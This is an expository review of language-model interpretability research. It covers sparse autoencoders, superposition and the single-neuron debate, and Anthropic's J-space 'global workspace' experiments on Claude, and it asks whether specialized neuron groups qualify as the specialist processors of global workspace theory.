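Features that don't coincide with neurons are hard to find, because researchers don't know in advance which directions to examine. Sparse autoencoders, which Deng and colleagues used to find language-specific features, approximate each activation vector a as

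a′ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

Here d₁ to dₖ are the learned directions, b is a constant vector, and the strengths z, computed from a, are zero or positive. There are usually many more directions than neurons in the layer. Training reduces the squared distance between a and a′ plus a penalty on the sum of the strengths, so the autoencoder learns to describe each vector with few directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

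The method has well-known faults. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that when the best autoencoders replace a model's activations at one layer with their approximations, the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. *Methodological disaster zone* says that training the autoencoders relies more on judgment than on established rules, and that they do worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of methods for detecting and steering concepts. The researcher also chooses how many directions to allow, so the number of features, like the number of latent experts, is not a finding about the model.

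For the study of specialization, the most serious fault of autoencoders is that they can find plausible features where training has produced none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that autoencoders and several other methods yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon that predicted emotional situations. The fact that people can interpret a feature is therefore weak evidence that the model learned or uses it, unless the same procedure fails to find interpretable features in an untrained network.

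### The case for single neurons

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped establish the idea of superposition but now thinks the field misread its founding examples. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, the neuron for cats and cars turned out to respond to a V shape common to both. Another early example seemed to show a car feature spread across unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata now says no later part of the network uses that combination.

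The essay's alternative explanation is that a neuron starts by detecting one input and gradually comes to detect related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs had nothing in common.

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a dense model, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron whose activation can be positive or negative has two. The figures depend on what counts as a single job and how many weak activations the audit includes.

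The companion paper is more systematic. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in three ways:

- Sparsity: on every token, they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in the model's experts to zero. This raised its loss by 2.9 percent.
- Description: they traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest.
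- Prediction: AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. With it, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Replacing strong activations with ones simulated from the description repaired 73 percent of the damage from ablation, measured against the most that could be repaired.

These results make it unlikely that neurons are arbitrary mixtures. The third is the most demanding, because a vague description might pick out relevant passages but wouldn't help much in simulating activations token by token. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic.

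The three-feature example passes a simple version of the first two tests, even though it has superposition by construction. Keeping only the stronger of the two activations for each feature gives readings of 1, 0.75 and 0.75. If only strong activations count, neuron 1's positive pole responds only to feature 1, neuron 2's positive pole only to feature 2, and neuron 2's negative pole only to feature 3. A layer with many more features than poles would be unlikely to show such a one-to-one match, so the Goodfire results limit how much superposition there can be but don't rule it out.

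### Dense models need more of their neurons

Tigges and colleagues tested a mixture of experts, in which a router has already selected the neurons that may act on a token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the sparsity test in 23 models, 17 of them dense, and measured how many neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9 percent. The table shows the results for the dense families.

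| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed, smallest model | Neurons needed, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 | 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 | 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 | 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 | 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons rises. Even the largest dense Gemma needs a much larger share than the 7.8 percent that Tigges and colleagues kept in their model's experts. Part of the gap arises because their figure excludes one expert, which they left untouched because it is always on. Including it raises the share to about 18 percent.

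Routing may also make neurons look more specialized than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons seemed selective only on the tokens that the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has run this check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends less on the token's identity.

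A small rise in loss can also mean a large drop in ability. Bushnaq points out that the same rise matters much more in a model that already predicts well, and recommends estimating how much less computing power it would have taken to train a model with the same higher loss. This advice applies as much to ablating neurons as to evaluating autoencoders.

Others question how far the results extend. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which texts the Goodfire team used and suggests harder ones, such as gibberish, malicious prompts and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. *Media Monitor* lists several sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who doesn't consider it a significant update to the field's overall picture. Whether there are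 separate groups depends on how much combinations of neurons matter, which Cammarata concedes is still an open question.

### Narrow jobs and distributed facts

Other studies support using neurons as a unit of analysis. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject-verb agreement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines networks that learn to imitate a feed-forward layer with sparse features. It describes many of those features as "neurons in disguise", and in those cases the feature and the neuron are the same thing.

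In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what those neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct activates on text about two unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the name "John" for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less.

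They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represent something related to the fact, so a fact can be distributed over many neurons that are each easy to interpret.

A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), found that individual neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. But the neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, perhaps because harm is too broad a category for one neuron to track.

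Adding "John" is a far narrower job for a neuron than handling language or physical reasoning. If every neuron had one such narrow job, the argument that a lesion is selective only because of superposition would be much weaker. We still wouldn't know whether neurons with related jobs form a group, just as a list of people's occupations doesn't show who works together.

### Where superposition is most likely

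In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons of feed-forward layers (often called MLP layers). Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably use more resources than superposition saved. Compression is also much more necessary in the stream. In Llama 2 7B, for example, the neurons outnumber the stream's coordinates by 86 to 1, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another.

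Linsefors also cites a method that divides a model's weights into components. It finds fewer components in use in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons. One would expect the opposite if those layers stored more features than they have neurons.

A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which gives single neurons a special mathematical status that single coordinates of the stream lack. Apart from some details of the rescaling step, one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that read from it and add to it, and get a model with exactly the same outputs.

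Superposition is therefore a stronger objection to the language-selective units of AlKhamissi and colleagues, which are coordinates of the residual stream, than to the neuron groups of Han and colleagues.

### Features that cluster by function

If features are the real parts of a model, they might form functional groups. In *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024), Yuxiao Li and colleagues looked for such groups among features that a sparse autoencoder had recovered from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. They clustered features that tended to be active in the same short stretches of text, then checked whether features in the same cluster also pointed in similar directions.

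They did, much more than chance would predict. With two clusters, one was mainly active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three, the English cluster split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for long scientific papers. Li and colleagues called the clusters "lobes", after the lobes of the brain.

Some of this match is nearly automatic. An autoencoder detects a feature largely by how far the activation vector points in the feature's direction, so features with similar directions tend to be active together whatever their function. The clusters also correspond to types of document, so, like Yu and colleagues' modules, they may only track the subject of a text.

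*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) introduces a method that builds each feature from a small set of neurons that are active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than sparse autoencoder features did. Related features reused particular combinations of neurons, which the researchers interpret as a hierarchy. One would expect this reuse if features shared neurons mostly with related features.

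*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also works with groups of neurons, but the behaviours it finds are at the level of single tokens. These groups are closer in scale to the circuits for one kind of grammatical agreement than to a lobe for mathematics.

### Shared inside a group, separate outside it

A layer can have superposition and still divide into separate groups of neurons. For example, in a layer of four neurons, neurons 1 and 2 could represent three language features as directions 120 degrees apart, and neurons 3 and 4 could represent three arithmetic features in the same way. No neuron would be dedicated to a single feature, but removing neurons 1 and 2 would eliminate all the language features and leave the arithmetic features intact.

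If we rotate the features so that each one divides equally between the two pairs of neurons, the language feature (1, 0, 0, 0), for example, becomes (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). The angles between the six features stay the same, so a map of their directions would still show a language lobe and an arithmetic lobe. But removing neurons 1 and 2 now halves the reading of every feature in both domains. Clusters of features therefore can't show that the clusters use separate neurons.

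The share s(G) can distinguish these cases. A researcher would use one set of language tasks to choose a group of neurons G, then use other language tasks and tasks from other domains to recover features from the same feed-forward layers. They would then calculate how much of each feature lies inside G. For a random direction, the expected share is the fraction of the layer's neurons that are in G.

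| Organization of the layer | Largest share in a single neuron | Group's share of language features | Group's share of other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per neuron, separate groups | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Features shared within separate groups | Well below 1 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
| Features shared across domains | Well below 1 | Similar to its share of other features | Similar to its share of language features |

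As a causal check, the researcher could ablate the language directions in one experiment and the whole group of neurons in another. If the domains share neurons, removing the neurons should harm arithmetic much more than removing the directions does. If the group is separate, neither ablation should harm arithmetic. Because autoencoders find features even in random networks, the researcher should also run the whole procedure on an untrained model, and preferably use more than one method of recovering features.

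The closest existing evidence comes from the thresholds that Han and colleagues tried in Qwen2.5-32B, and it suggests that domains partly share neurons. When they intervened on a small group of neurons that barely overlapped with those of other domains, the model kept much of its ability in the target domain. Intervening on a larger group did much more damage, but that group included neurons that other domains used.

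## Processing that continues outside a language model's workspace

Lesioning a model or examining its features can show whether it has separable parts. But a specialist processor must also be able to work without conscious access, and testing this requires a candidate for the workspace and a way to interfere with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) propose the J-space as a candidate. They found that much of a model's work continues when they alter the J-space or remove its most active contents. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they describe as a transformer without saying whether it is dense.

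### The Jacobian lens

People can usually put a conscious thought into words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, takes its name from the matrix of derivatives that they compute for each layer:

J = average of ∂z[t′] / ∂h[t]

Here h[t] is the residual stream at that layer and token position t, and z[t′] is the stream near the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. Each entry of J is the average change in one coordinate of z when one coordinate of h rises slightly. The researchers averaged over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, because an effect in a single passage may depend on what the passage is about.

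To read the stream at a layer, they multiply it by J, rescale the result and multiply it by the model's output matrix W:

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

The top-scoring words are the ones this vector would, on average, make the model more likely to output. Zhao and colleagues applied the output matrix directly, without J, when they looked for English in the middle layers. Including J corrects for how later layers change the vector, so the lens can produce meaningful words at earlier layers.

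One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens detects "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, "8". To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, the researchers measure how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the stream contains and swap the two amounts. If the stream contains 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", for example, the swap leaves 1 and 5. After the swap, Claude answers "6" instead of "8".

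### From word directions to the J-space

The lens gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than coordinates in the stream, so combinations of these directions could reproduce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually up to 25, each with a positive weight. The J-space is the set of all vectors these sparse combinations can produce. Any stream vector can then be split into a J-space part, the nearest of these combinations, and a remainder.

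The J-space part accounts for at most 10 percent of the variance in the model's activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. It holds meaningful content only in layers from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the model. Its words are mostly noise in earlier layers and mainly predictions of the next token in later ones.

About 25 J-space directions are typically active at once, but they often stand for related words. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, and only one or two in any single layer. When the words all came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words on the list soon appeared in the J-space, including those Claude had not yet read. The J-space may therefore hold a few ideas at a time, each spread over many words.

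Despite its small size, the J-space has most of the influence on multi-step reasoning. The researchers computed vectors for the unspoken intermediate steps in 90 two-step questions, then swapped either the J-space part of each vector or the remainder. Swapping the J-space part produced the answer that matched the new intermediate step on 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder produced it on 28 percent of trials, but that fell to 6 percent when the researchers also kept the J-space from changing in response.

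### Swapping Spanish for French

To find out which tasks bypass the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a Spanish passage without naming its language. They replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a question about the passage.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
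| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a passage with a French sentence inserted switches languages | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, when the model had to name the language or draw inferences from it, its answers followed the swap on essentially every trial. The swap had little effect on continuing the text or detecting a change of language. The name of the language was readable in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, so a word can be present there without the task depending on it.

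The swap covered only the question and left the passage's positions unchanged. The model could have continued in Spanish by using information from those positions, possibly including their J-space contents. But it had the same access to them when it named the language, and it still answered "French".

Tang and colleagues had changed the language a model writes in by raising the activations of language-specific neurons. Together with the swap, this suggests that a model can use one representation to select the language it writes in and another to report the language it is reading. However, neither study tested both interventions on the same model.

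### A character count that appears when a task needs it

When a model continues text with regular line breaks, it has to track the length of each line. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude 11 such passages and three tasks: continuing the text, giving the number of characters, and giving the first letter of that number. Claude did all three correctly on nearly every trial.

In one example, Claude continued the text and broke the line in about the right place, although no number appeared among the lens's top three words at any position. When the researchers asked for the count, Claude answered "46" and number words appeared at 20 positions. When they asked for the number's first letter, number words appeared at even more positions, although Claude answered only "F".

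The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The reported count changed to 65 (an exact replacement would give 66), and the letter changed to "S". The line break didn't move, but this adds little because there was no readable number to replace while Claude was continuing the text. The correct line breaks are stronger evidence, because they require information about line length that the J-space did not contain. The same information entered the J-space when a question required it. Dehaene and Naccache similarly allow that an unconscious process can contribute to consciousness at another time.

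The result was similar for verb tense. Claude could continue a passage in the past tense without "past" appearing in the J-space, but the word did appear when Claude was asked when the events took place.

Instructions can also change the J-space while barely changing how the model represents the text. When researchers asked Claude to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python, "python" became more active in the J-space. The instruction barely affected the direction that distinguishes real Python from other code, which they measured after removing its J-space part. Tests with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters gave the same result. Instructions moved these directions by about one standard deviation or less, while text that really had the property moved them by three to six.

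This resembles encapsulation, one of the properties that Dehaene and Naccache attribute to a module. But the test covered only one direction for each property, and a direction can resist an instruction without belonging to a module.

### An addition that leaves only its result

Arithmetic, for example, seems to happen outside the J-space, and its result then appears there. To solve (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude has to compute 21, then 42, then 49, and these numbers appear in the lens output in that order at increasing depth. Replacing 21 with 63 made the answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7) much more likely, and replacing 42 with 63 made 70 (63 + 7) more likely.

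Swapping the 4 or the 17, however, had essentially no effect. Gurnee and colleagues infer that the first addition takes place outside the J-space. In global workspace theory, a specialist would similarly work on its own and make only the result widely available.

The inference depends on how well the lens captures numbers. In another experiment, swapping countries changed the answer as expected on 42 of 48 trials, while swapping number words did so on none of 48. The failed swaps could mean either that the model calculates with small numbers outside the workspace or that it represents them in the workspace along directions the lens misses.

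### Removing the most active contents

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active word directions at every token position, over a range of layers. They left in place the directions for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would not just block the answer. The ablation was stronger when it covered more layers.

The heaviest ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to near zero. It had much less effect on most predictions in ordinary text. The table groups 12 of the 14 tasks in a wider comparison by how heavy ablation affected them.

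| Performance after heavy ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| At or near the intact model's score | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), finding the odd one out, copying an answer from a passage (SQuAD), judging sentiment, judging grammatical acceptability |
| Well below intact Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, answering trivia questions (TriviaQA), two-step questions, translating, writing sonnets |

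The other two tasks used the same school mathematics problems. The ablation did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, probably because the text held intermediate results that would otherwise have had to stay in the J-space.

The summary of Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space, but the TriviaQA result qualifies this. Without its most active J-space contents, Claude could still choose a fact from several options but was much worse at producing one itself.

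Most of the table shows a similar contrast. In the unaffected tasks, the model mainly chooses or copies an answer, while many of the impaired tasks require it to compose one. The ablation removes directions that represent words the model might say, so it could impair composition regardless of how much reasoning a task needs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the ablation also reduced performance on analogies and two-step questions, which have short answers.

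The result is a single dissociation, so a difference in difficulty between the tasks could also explain it. A lesion that impaired sentiment judgements but spared two-step reasoning would help rule this out. The Spanish experiment is less vulnerable to this objection because it compared tasks that depend on the same piece of information.

A narrower lesion switches off attention heads instead of removing word directions. The researchers chose the 1 percent of heads that copy J-space content between token positions most strongly and faithfully. With these heads off, the rate at which Claude reported a concept injected into the J-space fell from 54 to 9 percent, while switching off random heads did not lower it. In ordinary text, switching off the chosen heads changed the most likely next token at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for random heads.

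Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the study, calls the separation between routine processing and the J-space "substantial but not really absolute", because stronger or later ablations can also damage coherence. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablation in Haiku 4.5 made the model's descriptions of its experience less coherent before it changed their character. Routine processing may therefore be harder to separate from the J-space in smaller models.

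### The J-space may not be the whole workspace

A process that continues without the J-space could still depend on part of the workspace that the lens misses. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise this problem in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection of responses that Anthropic invited. Each J-space direction stands for one token, but a workspace might also represent concepts that no single token names, such as "sheepdog".

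Gurnee and colleagues found that the original lens's omission of longer words matters in practice. In one scenario, it showed only "black", while an extended version that includes longer words showed "blackmail". With the extended version, they could also change the model's answer about a composer's nationality by swapping "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven". Swapping the first token of each name had failed.

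This objection is weaker against the line-break result, because the same lens found the count when a question required it. The objection may still apply to abilities that survived the general ablation. That ablation also removed only ten directions at each position, although about 25 are usually active.

### Would any text predictor have such directions?

Another objection is that any model trained to predict text would have directions like these. In one sense this must be true, because researchers can compute J for any transformer, even one with random weights. The method also selects directions for their effect on later words, so they should be expected to have large effects inside the model. Butlin and colleagues point out that this selection could explain the directions' broad influence even if they have little else in common.

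The definition of the J-space doesn't determine which tasks will depend on it. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changes which author Claude names, but Claude still writes in Spanish, and the definition doesn't imply that result. If every well-trained model showed this pattern, the finding would be more general and just as real. Gurnee and colleagues found a J-space in a Claude model before its training as an assistant, but they don't know how early in training it appears.

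Hugging Face reproduced the readout in another model, Gemma 3 4B, which is dense and has 34 layers. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the output matrix alone revealed "spider" only after layer 26. The words are therefore readable in a dense model, but reading them can't show which tasks the model could still do without them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also replicated some of the findings in a model with publicly available weights.

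The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* criticizes the J-space on different grounds, arguing that it is an "unfalsifiable" way to track consciousness and that no control in the study fixes this, because all the experiments rely on the same method. This objection is to using the J-space as a measure of consciousness, and an experiment can still test whether line-breaking continues after a particular swap.

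### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Dehaene and Naccache find close parallels between Claude's J-space and the human workspace. The J-space has limited capacity, Claude can report its contents, and many parts of the model can use them. Claude relies on the J-space for flexible reasoning but does much of its routine processing without it.

They also list important differences. Unlike the workspace in their model of the brain, the J-space has no units of its own. Its directions lie in the same units that carry non-conscious content, which superposition makes possible. A researcher therefore can't separate the workspace from the rest of the model by sorting units into two groups. Zeroing a language-selective unit, as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, could disturb both the workspace and the rest of the model.

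Evidence of ignition, the sudden entry of information into the workspace, is incomplete. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested testing for it with stimuli of graded strength. Gurnee and colleagues later mixed the input vectors for two countries in different proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Activations in the early layers changed smoothly with the proportions, but from about 38 percent of the way through the model, they switched sharply from one country to the other. The part of the activations outside the J-space also began to switch sharply, though somewhat later, so this effect does not clearly mark the boundary of a workspace.

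Transformers also mostly lack recurrence. Recurrent loops in the brain sustain the contents of its workspace and can return them to the specialists that supplied them. In a transformer, a specialist in the early layers could receive a later layer's result only after the model had output it as a token. Dehaene and Naccache consider depth and generated text partial substitutes for recurrence.

Two further experiments followed from their suggestions. In the first, Claude read a sentence that implied France without naming it. With "France" removed from the early part of the J-space, Claude could still name the country but became about five times as likely to name France when asked for a different country. Producing the obvious answer evidently needs less of the workspace than suppressing it. In the second experiment, the last word of a sequence depended on the first word. Preliminary results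 suggest that ablating the J-space impairs prediction of the last word when other words separate the two, but not when they are adjacent.

### Outside the J-space is not one processor or many

None of these experiments establishes that separate specialists exist. Gurnee and colleagues write that transformers have "no obviously separable input processors", and that they have no evidence of clearly encapsulated modules outside the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache go further, saying that training creates a distinction between modules and a workspace. Their evidence concerns the workspace and the routine tasks that can bypass it, but doesn't identify boundaries between modules.

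Butlin and colleagues separate three claims that are easily confused when people talk about a "workspace": that a model has some representations it can report and use flexibly, that these form a unified stream, and that the stream connects specialized modules as workspace theory describes. They find strong evidence for the first claim and only suggestive evidence for the second. On the third, they suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in complexity and in how closely they are connected, which would make it unclear what broadcasting information to "all modules" means. Hugging Face states that transformers have no cleanly separated specialists, but the J-space experiments did not test for specialists, so they can't show that there are none.

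Gurnee and colleagues found that at most about 15 percent of sparse autoencoder features aligned with the J-space, excluding those that mainly trigger the next word. Features with little alignment often tracked syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. These features could belong to a few large processors, many small ones or a single system with no clear divisions.

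The part outside the J-space is defined only as what remains after subtracting the J-space part, so the definition leaves its internal structure open. Claude can continue Spanish text and break lines correctly without relying on the corresponding J-space contents, but it may use many of the same neurons for both tasks. Researchers could test this by suppressing the J-space and then ablating different groups of neurons. If ablating one group impaired the choice of language but not line breaking, and ablating another did the reverse, this double dissociation would be evidence of separate processing outside the workspace.

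## The argument that specialized neuron groups are separate processors

Han and colleagues found largely separate neuron groups for language and three kinds of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude can do much of its routine work when they alter or suppress its J-space. Neither team concludes that the neuron groups are the unconscious specialists of global workspace theory, but someone could argue for this from six premises:

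1. A specialist processor is anything with the five marks found in the theory's texts: a specialized function, separability, parallel operation, exchange through a workspace, and the ability to run without conscious access.
2. Dense models contain neuron groups with specialized functions.
3. These groups are separable from one another.
4. They work in parallel.
5. They exchange content mainly through a shared, limited channel.
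6. They can run without access to the workspace.

If all six claims are true, the groups are specialist processors. Direct evidence supports the claims about function and separability. The claims about parallelism, the channel and the workspace are harder to judge, because each has a weak reading that is true of almost any set of neurons.

### Whether the marks are enough

Baars, Dehaene and Naccache were describing processors they already believed the brain contains, but the argument depends on using their five marks as a definition. A true description of one thing can also fit others, as "egg-laying animal with a beak" fits both birds and turtles.

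Later theorists also disagree about the conditions, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini show by comparing three proposals. Patrick Butlin and colleagues asked in 2023 only for several specialized systems that can operate in parallel. VanRullen and Kanai want independent modules, each with its own high-level code, and a workspace that translates between the codes. Juliani and colleagues let the set of modules change over time as different populations of neurons become active. Neuron groups in a dense model fit VanRullen and Kanai's proposal badly, because they all read from and add to the same residual stream. They fit Juliani and colleagues' proposal better, since the important neurons differ from task to task. Some philosophers are looser still. Eric Schwitzgebel's draft book chapter *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* (2026) uses "modules" for specialized processes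 that work largely in isolation, without committing to a strict reading of the word.

A defender could give up the definition and treat the marks as evidence, with each additional mark making it more likely that a group is a processor. That is reasonable, but a mark is evidence only if groups that aren't processors tend to lack it. If a thousand neurons drawn at random would also have the mark, finding it in the neurons for physical reasoning is no evidence that they are a processor.

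### Functions and boundaries

The claim about function passes this test, since interfering with the neurons for one domain mostly hurt tasks in that domain. But a "domain group" is arguably a construction that researchers assemble from partly overlapping sets of neurons, one for each task. The size of these sets depends on a chosen threshold, and the boundaries between domains blur as the threshold is loosened.

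The defender can reply that Baars's processors have no fixed size or sharp boundaries either. This answers the worry about size and vagueness, but it doesn't show that the neurons in a group work together, as a "relatively unitary" set of processes should. The neurons that matter most for physical reasoning could belong to many small, unrelated mechanisms.

The parts of a model might also be separable without being groups of neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied small recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. In one task the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it had to pick the stronger of two stimuli. They looked for a double dissociation between these two tasks by removing a different part of the network's activity for each, and scored the result on an index where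 zero means no dissociation.

With the softplus activation function, a smooth version of ReLU, most neurons served mainly one task, and removing them by task gave a score of 0.59. With tanh, which squeezes values to between −1 and 1, most neurons served both tasks and the score was 0.00. Searching for a better way to divide the neurons raised it only to 0.08. But when Saha and colleagues rotated the coordinates and removed sets of directions instead of neurons, the score rose to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. The tanh network therefore had specialized structure that a search for specialized neurons would have missed.

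One could therefore restate the argument in terms of subspaces, meaning sets of directions. This makes separability easier to find, perhaps too easy, because any two directions that aren't parallel become separate coordinates under some linear transformation. The researchers limited how far the transformation could distort the space and tested the result on new data, so their scores aren't trivial.

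Their evidence from language models is weaker. They trained one subspace to place paraphrases close together and another to do the same for sentences with the same grammatical template, then checked which sentences were neighbours in each. The results show that meaning and grammar can be read separately from the same neurons, but not that the model computes them separately. A processor in Baars's sense does something, whereas a subspace may only store a result.

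### Parallel work

All the neurons in a feed-forward layer receive the same input vector and compute at the same time, so any two sets of neurons in a layer work in parallel, even sets chosen at random. The reasoning groups of Han and colleagues lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, so they pass this version of the test automatically.

*Working Memory or Global Workspace*, a blog post by izaktait, argues that a standard transformer can't have a global workspace. A workspace, it says, needs parallel sub-units that compete to submit information and then receive the winning information back, and a standard transformer can't combine recurrence and parallel processing in this way. The post is right that a single pass through the model has no recurrence, but each layer does plenty of parallel processing.

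The theory requires that two specialists can each do their own task on the same input without interfering with each other. Han and colleagues can't show this because they gave their models one task at a time. Their detective novel example describes such a case, but they didn't test anything like it.

A suitable prompt would need physical and social reasoning at once, with neither depending on the other. One example is "A stone falls into a pond just as Ali hears that he has lost the competition. Answer yes only if the stone sinks and Ali is sad." If a model gets 90 percent of the physical questions and 90 percent of the social questions right when they are asked separately, and the two processes are independent, it should get both parts right about 81 percent of the time. The experimenter would compare these mixed prompts with prompts that contain two physical or two social questions of the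 same difficulty. If each domain has its own processor, two questions from the same domain should interfere with each other more than questions from different domains do.

The experimenter would also have to check at which tokens and layers each kind of processing happens, because a model can process the stone at one token and Ali's feelings at another, and might do one in earlier layers than the other. Replacing the activations of the physical neurons at a given layer and position should change only the answer about the stone, and replacing those of the social neurons should change only the answer about Ali. Replacing the activations of an equal number of randomly chosen neurons would serve as a control.

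Dehaene and Naccache report that Claude's arithmetic got moderately worse when it also had to hold a concept in mind, which hints at interference. They take this as a sign that the workspace has limited capacity, which is different from competition within a specialist. In the test with Ali and the stone, a shared bottleneck should reduce performance on mixed pairs about as much as on pairs from one domain.

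### The residual stream as a shared channel

Neurons pass their results on through the residual stream, so any set of neurons, even a random one, exchanges content through a shared channel. The premise therefore depends on whether that channel is limited and on what happens to the content in it.

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, treats the stream as a counterpart of the workspace and looks for ignition in it, meaning the sudden entry of information. Rahbar masked different shares of the words in a text and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the stream at every layer. The probe had to detect, for instance, whether a sentence was grammatical. The index is the steepness β of the S-shaped curve that best fits the probe's accuracy:

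accuracy(ℓ) = low + (high − low) / (1 + e^(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

Here ℓ is the layer, ℓ₀ is the midpoint of the rise, and "low" and "high" are the levels where the curve starts and ends. A large β means the information becomes readable abruptly.

The average β was 130.0 for nine dense transformers and 68.7 for two Mamba models, which use a recurrent state instead of attention to carry information along the text. Rahbar attributes the gap to attention, which can broadcast information widely. The index seems to reflect something about language, because shuffling the labels lowered the average from 113.1 to 11.8.

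Other results are less favourable. Steepness didn't rise consistently with model size or with the share of words left visible. Rahbar had predicted from the theory that a stronger stimulus, meaning more visible words, would produce a sharper transition, but several models had their steepest curves when most of the words were hidden. Three of the four predictions that Rahbar fixed in advance failed as stated.

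The averages are also hard to interpret. Nearly a quarter of the fits reached the maximum allowed value of 300, mostly when the masking left little for the probe to detect. Without these fits, the average is still higher for the transformers (77.2) than for Mamba (36.4). But the smaller Mamba model averaged 111, more than the smallest GPT-2 (105) and the smallest Pythia (60). By Rahbar's formula, most of the rise in accuracy happens within 4.39/β layers. Even with a β of 68.7, most of the rise would happen in less than a tenth of one layer, which is hard to reconcile with the almost straight curves Rahbar describes for the larger Mamba.

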